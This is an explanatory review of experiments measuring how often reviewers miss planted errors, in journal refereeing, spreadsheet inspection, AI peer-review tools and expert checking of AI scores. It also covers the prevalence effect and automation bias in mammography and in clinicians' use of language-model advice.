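*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger test at the BMJ, a general medical journal. The researchers put nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers and sent all three to 607 reviewers. On average the reviewers found 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers, so they missed 71%, 70% and 67%. Some reviewers received training after the first paper, but it made little difference. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training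 may improve error detection slightly.

Reviewers varied widely around these averages. *Keep calm and carry on* reports a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of errors found in the first paper. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of finding each error, independently of the others, the standard deviation would be about 1.4. Some reviewers were therefore probably much more thorough than others. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that nearly a quarter of reviewers found at most one of the nine errors. A journal that picks one of these reviewers may miss nearly all of a paper's errors.

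A referee who finds one fatal flaw can recommend rejection without looking for the rest, so a miss rate of 70% per error does not mean that 70% of bad papers get published. But the reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection noticed the most frequently identified error, a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, compared with less than 40% of those who didn't. The average miss rate is therefore too low for papers that get past a referee.

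Reviewers also miss errors that bear directly on a paper's main claim. In another experiment, *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% of reviewers of a fictitious manuscript did not notice that its results failed to support its conclusions. The result a paper reports can also affect how many errors reviewers find. In *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review*, Emerson and colleagues (2010) gave reviewers one of two versions of a fabricated manuscript, with identical methods but either a positive result or no effect. Reviewers found more errors in the version with no effect.

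### Spreadsheets and code

Spreadsheet inspectors do better than referees, although they usually have a narrower task. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, asked 60 students to inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, and tried to stop them from rushing. Working alone, they found 63%, a miss rate of 37%. Two earlier studies by Galletta and colleagues gave similar results. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that individuals found 51% of planted errors in one and 66% in the other. (*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) gives 56% for the first.)

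Professional accountants in the first Galletta study found slightly more errors than business students, but people with a lot of spreadsheet experience found no more than people with little. What reviewers check and how fast they work seem to matter more. In Panko's study, inspectors were much worse at finding errors in long formulas than in short ones. *Sarbanes-Oxley* cites studies of programmers and proofreaders in which people who worked faster found fewer errors.

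After working alone, Panko's students met in groups of three to inspect the spreadsheet again. The groups missed 17% of the errors, more than three times the 5% (0.37³) expected if all the errors had been equally hard to find and the students had missed them independently.

*An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) suggests that poor teamwork was not why Panko's groups missed errors. Students in the 2008 experiment worked alone. The researchers then formed every possible combination of three students on paper and counted the errors that at least one of the three had corrected. The average was 81%, almost the same as for Panko's real groups, whose whole gain also came from pooling what the members had already found. A better explanation is that some errors are hard for everyone to find. If 15% of the errors were invisible to everyone and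 each student missed 26% of the rest, individuals would miss 37% and groups of three would miss about 16%.

Professional software teams also miss errors. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) puts their detection rate at 60% to 80%, slightly below the range given earlier.

### Experts checking an AI system's assessments

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured the false-alarm rate as well as the miss rate, unlike the studies above. The paper's AI system, also called EduPanel, scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten of these qualities without help. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, and rated how much they agreed with each.

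Dong and colleagues had changed some of the scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong and asked them to verify its output, but did not mention the planted errors. They later discarded the planted errors that the experts could not fairly have been expected to recognise, which left 26. They counted an error as caught if the expert rated their agreement as 1 or 2 out of 5. By that standard, the experts missed 56% of the errors. The experts also disagreed with 10% of the correct scores.

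In the signal detection model described earlier, these two rates correspond to a sensitivity of about 1.13, roughly half that of the reviewer in the worked example, who has the same false-alarm rate. The experts could have missed fewer errors by objecting more readily, but to reduce their miss rate to 20%, they would have had to reject about 39% of the correct scores.

Larger errors were easier to catch. The experts caught 29% of scores that were wrong by two points, 41% of those wrong by three and 55% of those wrong by four, where the AI system had given the worst possible score instead of the best, or the reverse. They caught undeserved praise more often (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

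| Reviewers | Planted errors | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal referees (Godlee) | 8 in one paper | about 75% | not given |
| Journal referees (Schroter) | 9 major errors in each of three papers | 67% to 71% | not given |
| Students working alone (Panko) | 8 in one spreadsheet | 37% | not given |
| The same students in groups of three | 8 in one spreadsheet | 17% | not given |
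| Teaching experts (Dong) | 26 wrong scores for 12 videos | 56% | 10% |

Research on automation bias addresses the separate question of whether people do worse when they see a wrong score than when they see no score.

### What happens when errors are rare

All these tests contained far more errors than most finished work does. Dong and colleagues changed 34 of 120 scores, or 28%. Such tests may underestimate the miss rate in ordinary work because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare (the prevalence effect).

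*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. Participants looked for a tool in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when only 1% did. At 1% prevalence, a 7% miss rate would have left an unnoticed tool in 0.07% of images. The actual share was 0.30%, more than four times as high.

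There are two plausible explanations. People may demand stronger evidence before they report something rare, which is a higher decision threshold, or they may stop looking sooner, which resembles the reduced checking in Lijo's model.

A higher threshold can be perfectly sensible. Suppose a missed error does L times as much harm as a false alarm. A reviewer who wants to minimise total harm should set the threshold at

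c = d′/2 + ln((1 − e) / (e × L)) / d′

The threshold rises as the error rate falls. The reviewer in the worked example, who misses 20% of errors when 5% of items contain one, has the right threshold if L is about 12. If she kept the same sensitivity and always adjusted her threshold correctly, her results would be:

| Error rate | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3% | 54% | 0.6% |
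| 20% | 6% | 29% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 20% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 0.5% | 60% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

A manager who tests her with errors in 20% of items and then applies the 6% miss rate to work with an error rate of 0.5% will expect an escape rate of about 0.03%. The true figure is ten times as high. (People in the tool experiment adjusted less than this ideal reviewer would, so the formula illustrates the direction of the effect better than its size.)

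The experiments support both explanations. Wolfe and colleagues found that prevalence changed people's threshold for reporting a target but not their sensitivity (*Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, 2007). Wolfe and Van Wert varied prevalence gradually during a simulated baggage search (*Varying Target Prevalence Reveals Two Dissociable Decision Criteria in Visual Search*, 2010). As targets became rarer, people raised their threshold and also decided sooner that nothing was there.

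Some of the misses may be slips by people who have got used to answering "no". In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people take back their last answer, and most of the effect disappeared. But in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed*, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that it persisted in a harder task. An "undo" button is easy to add, but it can't help a reviewer who never saw the error.

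Experienced professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 X-rays of breast cancers and 50 normal ones to a hospital's screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half contained cancer, they missed 12%. The later session differed from normal work in other ways as well, so prevalence may not explain the whole gap. Still, this is close to the comparison a manager needs, because it shows how much a convenient test can overstate how well professionals detect errors in their normal work.

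The most promising remedy in the 2007 study was to interrupt the work with short practice periods in which targets were common and people got immediate feedback. This kept their threshold lower when they went back to searching for rare targets without feedback. Several other attempts to change the threshold failed. An organisation that already plants errors to measure its reviewers could also use them for practice, but it would need to exclude the practice periods when estimating the ordinary miss rate.

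These experiments all involve searching images. A person checking a contract or a program also has to understand it, and may respond differently when errors are rare. Until someone measures this, it would be unwise to assume the effect is absent from written work, because both explanations apply equally well there.

### When someone else is checking too

People may also try less hard when they share the work, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean Back or Lean In?*, asked people to look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot had already marked the defects it found. The robot was reliable but missed five defects.

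People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, a miss rate of 16%, and people working with the robot found 3.3, a miss rate of 34%. Both groups looked at almost the whole of each board and said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working with the robot paid less attention to what they looked at. If they are right, a manager cannot detect the problem by checking how long reviewers spend or how many pages they open.

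This comparison is especially useful for estimating dependence because both groups were looking for the same five defects, so shared difficulty cannot explain the difference between them. In the formula that nuclear engineers use for a second check, the increase corresponds to a weight of (0.34 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16), or about 21%, which is between moderate and high dependence. This weight measures only the effect of sharing the work, and any effect of shared difficulty would add to it. The estimate is rough because it is based on only five defects.

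The prevalence effect could also have contributed, along with any loafing, because unmarked defects were rare once the robot had marked nearly all of them. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports an earlier experiment in which people who shared the job of monitoring an automated process with another person cross-checked it less often than people who did the job alone.

### How much AI checkers overlap

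Several AI checkers can all miss the same errors, even if they don't get bored or leave the work to a colleague. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, so every system missed the other seven.

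Litvak concludes that the systems' errors are only partly correlated and that combining the systems is worthwhile. Pooling did reduce the number of missed errors from 29 to 7. But if the eleven systems he lists had missed errors independently, their joint miss rate would have been about 0.015%, the product of their individual miss rates, and they would almost certainly have caught all 100 errors. Running the same general-purpose model three times caught no more errors than running it once.

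All seven undetected errors were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. Adding more systems of the same kind would probably not help much with such errors, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

Pooling also gives editors more comments to read, a burden that the 93 does not reflect. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms, and the more successful systems generally made more comments. An editor who skims such a list may miss errors that the systems found.

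Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured both detection and false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, and also had the AI reviewers examine clean copies. Their own system, Skepthical, looks up cited papers and runs code to check calculations. It caught 71% of errors in the astrophysics papers and 77% in the machine-learning papers. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 61% and 81%. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the comments on clean copies were clearly false. (This is a share of comments, so it is not comparable with the false-alarm rate of the teaching experts, which is a share of correct items.)

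Pairs of systems tended to catch the same astrophysics errors, with correlations ranging from 0.2 to 0.54. Skepthical and Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic that had the same detailed instructions, missed 29.4% and 39.0% of the errors, respectively. If their misses were independent, 11.5% of the errors would get past both. Their correlation of 0.27 raises this to about 17.5%, a coincident-failure ratio of about 1.5.

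Some of this dependence comes from differences between types of error. When Zubeldia and colleagues looked only at misrepresented citations, or only at numerical mistakes, the correlation between the same two systems' misses was about 0.04, close to independence. But both systems missed many more of the citation errors than of the numerical ones, so pooling the types makes their misses look related. An organisation that knows the mix of errors in its work could estimate joint misses for each type and add them up. If it has only one overall miss rate for each system, it has to allow for the dependence.

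A system's miss rate also depends on the instructions people give it. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older, openly available models on 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers. The models caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check the numbers and figures. In the astrophysics test, more detailed instructions raised Claude Code's detection rate from 29% to 61% with the same model and tools. With the shorter instructions, the agent could have run calculations to check the papers but never did.

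### Planted errors and natural ones

An experimenter who plants errors also decides how hard they are to find. The AI models caught practically all of the errors in Litvak's first set, so he made them subtler until the test could distinguish between systems. The 71% is partly a result of that choice. He also drew the errors evenly from his list of categories, though some kinds are surely more common than others in real papers. Ideally he would weight each category by its natural frequency, but nobody knows those frequencies, and one can't estimate them from the errors reviewers find if there are some kinds reviewers never find.

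Experimenters cannot reliably judge in advance how hard an error will be to catch. Zubeldia and colleagues classed their errors as subtle, clear or blatant. For general mistakes in the machine-learning papers, the systems caught 71% of the subtle ones, 45% of the clear ones and 81% of the blatant ones. The "subtle" errors were things like typos and repeated words, which were easier to notice than a contradiction between the methods and the results.

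Many researchers also discard planted errors that a reviewer could not fairly be expected to find. Dong and colleagues dropped eight of their 34 changed scores because the experts had no clear consensus or because recognising the error required knowledge that was not in the video. Alharbi kept the contradicting evidence in each paper so that every error was detectable in principle. These choices are reasonable in a test of skill, but the resulting miss rates are too low for work in which some errors cannot be detected from the document alone. One video in the EduPanel study contained an unplanted error that could not be detected from the video alone. The narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong stage of cell division, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, although EduPanel flagged it.

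Who plants the errors also matters. Pixtral-Large, one of the two models tested in Alharbi's study, had also proposed the errors. It caught more of them than the other model, perhaps because it is a better reviewer or because it found its own kind of error easier to recognise. In ordinary work, by contrast, reviewers may be more likely to miss errors they would have made themselves. This tendency can't be measured with planted errors alone, so these experiments don't provide a coincident-failure ratio for authors and reviewers.

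Participants may also behave differently because they expect to find something. Schroter and colleagues told their reviewers that the papers were part of a study, which could have made them more careful. But the evidence that this matters for referees is weak. Godlee's experiment included one group that did not know it was in a study. Combined with an otherwise identical group that did know, it found an average of 1.9 errors, while the other groups averaged 1.7 to 2.1. The radiologists did much better in the special session than in their normal work, but cancers were also far more common there. To separate the effect of being tested from the effect of prevalence, an experimenter would have to tell only some reviewers about the test and keep errors equally rare for everyone.

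## Experiments on automation bias

A test with planted errors measures how many errors people miss, but not how many of those misses the machine caused. The teaching experts who accepted 56% of EduPanel's wrong scores might have misjudged some of the same videos on their own. To isolate the machine's effect, a researcher has to compare people who get wrong advice, or no warning when they needed one, with people who do the same work without a machine.

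Many experiments compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so the difference they measure combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. Suppose people are correct 60% of the time alone, 80% with right advice and 40% with wrong advice. Wrong advice raises their error rate by 20 percentage points, but the comparison gives a difference of 40. An estimate of how much the machine raises the miss rate should include only the 20 points.

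### Omission and commission errors

*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) traces the term *automation bias* to a study of pilots in a simulated flight. Researchers distinguish two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In a *commission error*, a person follows the machine's wrong advice even though better evidence contradicts it. A writer using a spellchecker can make the first kind by overlooking a misspelling because the program didn't underline it, and the second by accepting a "correction" that changes the meaning of a sentence.

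Omission errors raise the miss rate on whatever the machine fails to flag. Commission errors raise it when the machine approves faulty work or produced that work itself. Commission errors can also produce false alarms, if the machine flags something correct and the reviewer agrees.

### Students with an unreliable monitor

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested both kinds of error with 80 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge entered a red zone. Half of them had a computerised aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told them that the aid could make mistakes but the map and gauges were always accurate.

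Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six:

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Misses among 6 unannounced events | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. Both groups faced the same six events, so the difference measures how much the aid raised the miss rate. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. This result is harder to interpret because the students without the aid received no instructions.

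*Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) reported an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as a warning about modern cockpits. They write in the abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) that students without the automated aid out-performed those with it. This is true for the events the aid failed to announce, but students with the aid gave more correct responses overall because it helped them with the ordinary events, which were far more common.

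### How the result changes the formula

The aid failed to announce 6% of events. Unaided students missed 3% of those events, while students using the aid missed 41%. Multiplying 6% by the unaided rate predicts that the aid and the student will both miss 0.18% of all events. The actual figure was 2.46%, about 14 times as high. Anyone estimating how many errors get past both a machine and a person therefore needs the person's miss rate on the machine's errors, measured while the person is using the machine. The unaided miss rate can be far too low, even when measured on the same material.

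The formula that nuclear engineers use for a second check gives a weight of (0.41 − 0.03) / (1 − 0.03), or about 39%, which is between moderate and high dependence. Shared difficulty can't explain this dependence, because the unaided students found these events easy.

To decide whether the aid is worth having, one also needs to know how much it helps when it is right. Let q be the share of items on which the machine fails, G the amount by which it lowers a person's error rate when it is right, and H the amount by which it raises that rate when it fails. The machine reduces total errors if

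(1 − q) × G > q × H

which is the same as

q < G / (G + H)

In Skitka's experiment, the aid lowered the error rate by 12.7 percentage points when it worked (G). It raised the error rate by about 38 points when it failed to announce an event. When it gave a wrong instruction, it raised the rate by 65 points, if unaided students would have made no errors there, as the scores in the table imply. These two increases average about 51 points, so the break-even failure rate is 12.7 / (12.7 + 51), or about 20%. The aid failed on 12% of events, below the break-even rate, so it reduced errors overall, from 16.3 to 11.3 per 100.

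This calculation assumes that every error does the same harm and that people would rely on the aid just as much if it failed more often. If a missed alarm is much worse than a wrong button press, an aid that reduces the total number of errors could still make the work less safe.

### Why people miss what the machine misses

Skitka's students underestimated the aid. On average they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. This counts against the simplest explanation, that people trust the machine too much and stop paying attention. In Lijo's model of checking time, a reviewer who overestimates the error rate checks more than she needs to, so these students should have been too careful. Perhaps they had too little at stake, since they took part for course credit and missing an event had no consequences for them.

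Alberdi and colleagues argue in the 2009 paper that "complacency" is too simple an explanation, and describe several other ways a machine can cause omission errors. A person may search less thoroughly, or notice something suspicious but dismiss it because the machine did not mark it. A person may also start to require stronger evidence before acting without a prompt. For example, a doctor who would normally order further tests on a doubtful X-ray might wait to see whether the computer marks it.

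False alarms can also cause misses. A more sensitive program usually produces more false prompts, and people need time to examine each one. If that leaves them less time to search the rest of the material, they may miss errors there even if they don't particularly trust the program.

Other researchers suggest that people deliberately rely on an imperfect aid to save their attention for other work, which would be sensible for someone with too much to do. The flight experiment offers little support for this suggestion. Students with the aid followed the target no better than students without it, and found the experiment just as difficult.

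People may also be wrong about how much they checked. In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots tended to "remember" seeing evidence they expected but that was not there. Reviewers may therefore sincerely but wrongly report that they verified the machine's answer.

Some of the effect also occurs when advice comes from a person, so a reviewer who defers to machines may defer to a confident colleague too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, which they believed came from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

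### Prompts in breast-cancer screening

The most detailed early evidence from professionals comes from mammography. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) wanted to know how often readers miss a cancer that the computer has missed, a figure they needed for the sequential model described earlier. An existing British trial contained too few computer failures, so they assembled 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The computer had put no marks on nine of the cancers and had marked only the wrong places on another eleven.

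Twenty readers examined the cases with the computer's prompts and recalled only 52% of the cancers for further tests. This was so low that Alberdi and colleagues then asked 19 other readers to examine the same cases without prompts:

| Computer's output | Miss rate with prompts | Miss rate without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer correctly marked | 19% | 10% |
| Only wrong places marked | 47% | 34% |
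| No marks | 79% | 54% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays. Leaving these out reduces the miss rates on unmarked cancers to 67% with prompts and 46% without, a difference of 21 percentage points.

Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random, which weakens the comparison. The first group also missed more of the correctly marked cancers, where the prompts should have helped, although it included 12 radiologists to the second group's six and might have been expected to do better. That difference was not statistically significant, but it leaves open the possibility that the first group was simply less inclined to recall patients.

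The results for healthy patients also suggest a change in the decision threshold. Among the cases with no marks, readers with prompts recalled 6% of the healthy patients, compared with 12% for readers without prompts. In the signal detection model, this change in threshold alone would reduce the share of unmarked cancers recalled from 46% to about 32%. The actual share was 21%, so a little over half of the fall is consistent with greater reluctance to recall and the rest with a reduced ability to recognise cancers. (This is a rough calculation from group averages.)

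Readers may have had a good reason to raise their threshold. They had all taken part in the earlier trial, where an unmarked X-ray was quite likely to be normal: each set of 60 cases contained only one or two unmarked cancers and between six and eleven unmarked healthy cases. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and Alberdi and colleagues had tried to hide this change. Five of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire thought the prompts were more useful than before. The experiment shows the effect of a machine getting worse without its users noticing, and this effect may be smaller when the machine's performance is stable.

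A newer study avoided comparing different people by having the same ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examine 60 cases both with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median miss rate rose from 29% without prompts to 61% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. This is direct evidence of reduced attention, unlike the circuit board experiment, where people looked at nearly everything but still overlooked defects.

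All of these comparisons are between a machine that failed to flag something and no machine at all, so one can convert them into dependence weights:

| People and material | Miss rate alone | Miss rate when the machine missed it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, unannounced events | 3% | 41% | 39% |
| Mammogram readers, no marks | 46% | 67% | 39% |
| Mammogram readers, only wrong places marked | 33% | 45% | 18% |
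| Mammogram readers in the eye-tracking study | 29% | 61% | 45% |

The second and third rows leave out the six cancers that were probably invisible. The circuit-board experiment gave a weight of about 21%. The tasks are too different for their results to be averaged, but none of the results is close to zero. Like the circuit-board weight, the weights in the table leave out shared difficulty, which had already raised the unaided miss rate in Alberdi's set.

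### Readers who gained and readers who lost

In the original British trial, 50 readers each examined 180 cases twice, once with prompts and once without. The trial found no significant effect of prompts on average. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, looked for opposite effects that might have cancelled out. Using the readings without prompts, they measured each reader's ability as the share of cancers they recalled minus the share of healthy patients they recalled, and each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it.

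Prompts led the 44 less discriminating readers to recall 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), or about 32 more correct decisions out of 1,980. But they led the six best readers to recall 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers (3.4 to 25.7), or about 13 fewer correct decisions out of 90. An average over all readers and cancers would hide both effects.

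The computer marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the difficult ones, which may explain the omission errors described above. The best readers got little help with the cases where their skill mattered most, and the lack of a mark may have made them doubt their own judgment.

The harm to the best readers is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the group cutoffs after seeing where the effects were largest. They also identified the best readers by how they performed without prompts, and people who do unusually well once tend to do a little worse the next time. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this second problem was unlikely to matter much, but six readers are too few to settle the question.

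These results concern a program from the early 2000s that put about two marks on each case. Modern systems are much better, and the largest recent trial shows that they can reduce total misses. Sánchez reports that the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening missed 19.5% of cancers, compared with 26.2% for standard reading, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. Automation bias may still lead radiologists to miss more of the cancers that the AI misses, but if the AI misses few enough, the total can fall anyway.

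### Wrong advice compared with right advice

In the best-known recent experiment on automation bias, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

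Sánchez gives the results in the first two columns of figures below. The last two columns are estimates that assume a reader copies the suggestion with a fixed probability and otherwise judges the image alone:

| Reader's experience | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Share of advice copied | Implied accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60% | 49% |
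| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37% | 72% |

The share copied is the difference between the first two figures. For inexperienced readers it is 60%, so they judge the remaining 40% of cases themselves. If they are correct on 19.8% of all cases with wrong advice, their accuracy when judging alone is 0.198 / 0.40, or about 49%.

On this assumption, wrong advice lowers inexperienced readers' accuracy by about 30 percentage points, half of the 60-point fall in the table, and very experienced readers' accuracy by about 27 points. The very experienced readers copy the advice less often, but they lose more accuracy each time they do. With 30% of suggestions wrong, as in the experiment, inexperienced readers would still do better with the advice than without it (62% correct instead of 49%), while very experienced readers would do slightly worse (71% instead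 of 72%).

The experiment can't be used to check these estimates, because Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the radiologists without AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment*. Real readers probably also reject wrong advice more often than right advice, whereas the calculation assumes they can't tell the difference. The experiment shows that even very experienced radiologists often follow wrong suggestions, but the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% does not measure how much a faulty AI system would raise a reader's error rate.

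Another study did have a baseline. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describe a simulated diagnosis task with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy well below what people achieved without advice. Right advice made a correct decision ten times as likely. (That is presumably a ratio of odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less.)

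### Advice from language models

Advice from a language model may be harder to reject than a mark on an X-ray, because it comes with fluent reasons. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. Half received the model's normal suggestions. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three cases. The physicians given faulty suggestions reasoned less accurately than the others, even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The trial compared faulty advice with normal advice, so it does not show whether the physicians would have done better without a model.

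A breast-imaging simulation adds detail about who follows wrong advice. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 fictional cases, written by ChatGPT and checked by two specialists. For each case, each trainee saw either a right or a wrong AI estimate of the cancer risk. The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points.

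| Trainees | Correct management with right estimate | With wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early stage | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Among early-stage trainees, correct management fell most in cancer cases, where a falsely low estimate reduced it from 92% to 48%. Advanced trainees managed these cases correctly slightly more often with the wrong estimate (96% versus 88%), though the difference may well be due to chance.

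Experience seems to have had a much stronger effect here than in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, but these trainees read a written description of the findings and didn't have to interpret an image. An advanced trainee who reads a textbook description of cancer beside a low risk estimate can see that one of them must be wrong. The advanced trainees apparently noticed the conflict, since their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for early-stage trainees. Experience may protect people less when the evidence is ambiguous.

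The simulation also had no group without AI. If early-stage trainees copied the estimates in the way assumed for the radiologists, they would have followed 32% of them and been correct 67% of the time without AI. Wrong advice would then have lowered their accuracy by about 21 percentage points rather than 32.

Evidence from working clinics is more reassuring. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot that interviewed patients at two Chinese hospitals and wrote a report for the specialist, including possible diagnoses and tests. They randomly assigned 2,069 patients to see one of 111 specialists with or without such a report. If specialists copied the chatbot, their notes should look different when they had its report. A program used to tell the two kinds of notes apart did little better than chance, and Tao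 and colleagues found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They call this compelling evidence that specialists did not directly adopt the chatbot's output.

It is good evidence that the chatbot did not broadly change medical practice. It is weaker evidence about how often specialists would miss the chatbot's errors, because Tao and colleagues did not plant any. Among patients with a chatbot report, the specialist's notes disagreed with it in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, depending on the type of information. In many other cases the specialist had left that part of the notes blank. If the chatbot usually reached the same conclusion a specialist would have reached anyway, the notes would look almost the same whether or not the specialist copied it. A few copied errors among hundreds of good suggestions would be just as hard to detect.

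### Too little reliance on correct advice

People also reject advice that they should accept. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), an interview with the management researcher Alex Moehring, describes an experiment in which fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than if they had simply accepted its answer. They sometimes overruled it when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. Moehring and his colleagues attribute this mainly to overconfidence, because the fact-checkers behaved as if their own information was more accurate than it was.

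In a second experiment, more than 225 radiologists received help from an AI system that was more accurate than about three-quarters of them. The help didn't make them more accurate on average. They moved their assessments toward the AI's, but not by enough. Sánchez reports a similar result from a randomised trial with a language model. Physicians who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases, those who could not scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

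So one can't predict how a person will perform with a machine by assuming that people always defer to it. In the formula above, ignoring good advice makes G smaller. A reviewer who rejects much of the machine's correct advice and follows some of its wrong advice could easily make more errors than she would alone, even if the machine is more accurate than she is.

Seeing the AI's predictions made the radiologists more accurate when those predictions were confident, particularly when they indicated that a patient was healthy, but less accurate when they were uncertain. Moehring attributes this to the radiologists treating the AI's assessment as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a blurred patch makes a radiologist slightly suspicious and also slightly raises the AI's estimate of the probability of disease. If she counts that estimate as separate evidence,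 she will become too confident that something is wrong.

### What reduces automation bias

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer should help in principle. The instructions in the British mammography trial told readers to examine the X-rays before looking at the prompts. According to Alberdi and colleagues (2009), the prescribed procedure also forbade readers to cancel a recall because the computer had not marked anything. A reader who follows both rules, and looks as carefully the first time as she would alone, can't miss more cancers because of the computer. But the prompts can only lead her to add recalls, so false alarms may increase.

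But the readers in Alberdi's 2004 experiment were also told to look at the X-rays first, and they missed more cancers than readers without prompts. Telling people to decide first doesn't ensure that they do, and someone who knows that help is coming may look less carefully. Software could require people to record a decision before it reveals the machine's answer, but it couldn't make them look carefully. The experts in the EduPanel study did score every video before they saw the AI's scores, but the study had no group that saw the AI's scores first, so it can't show whether this helped.

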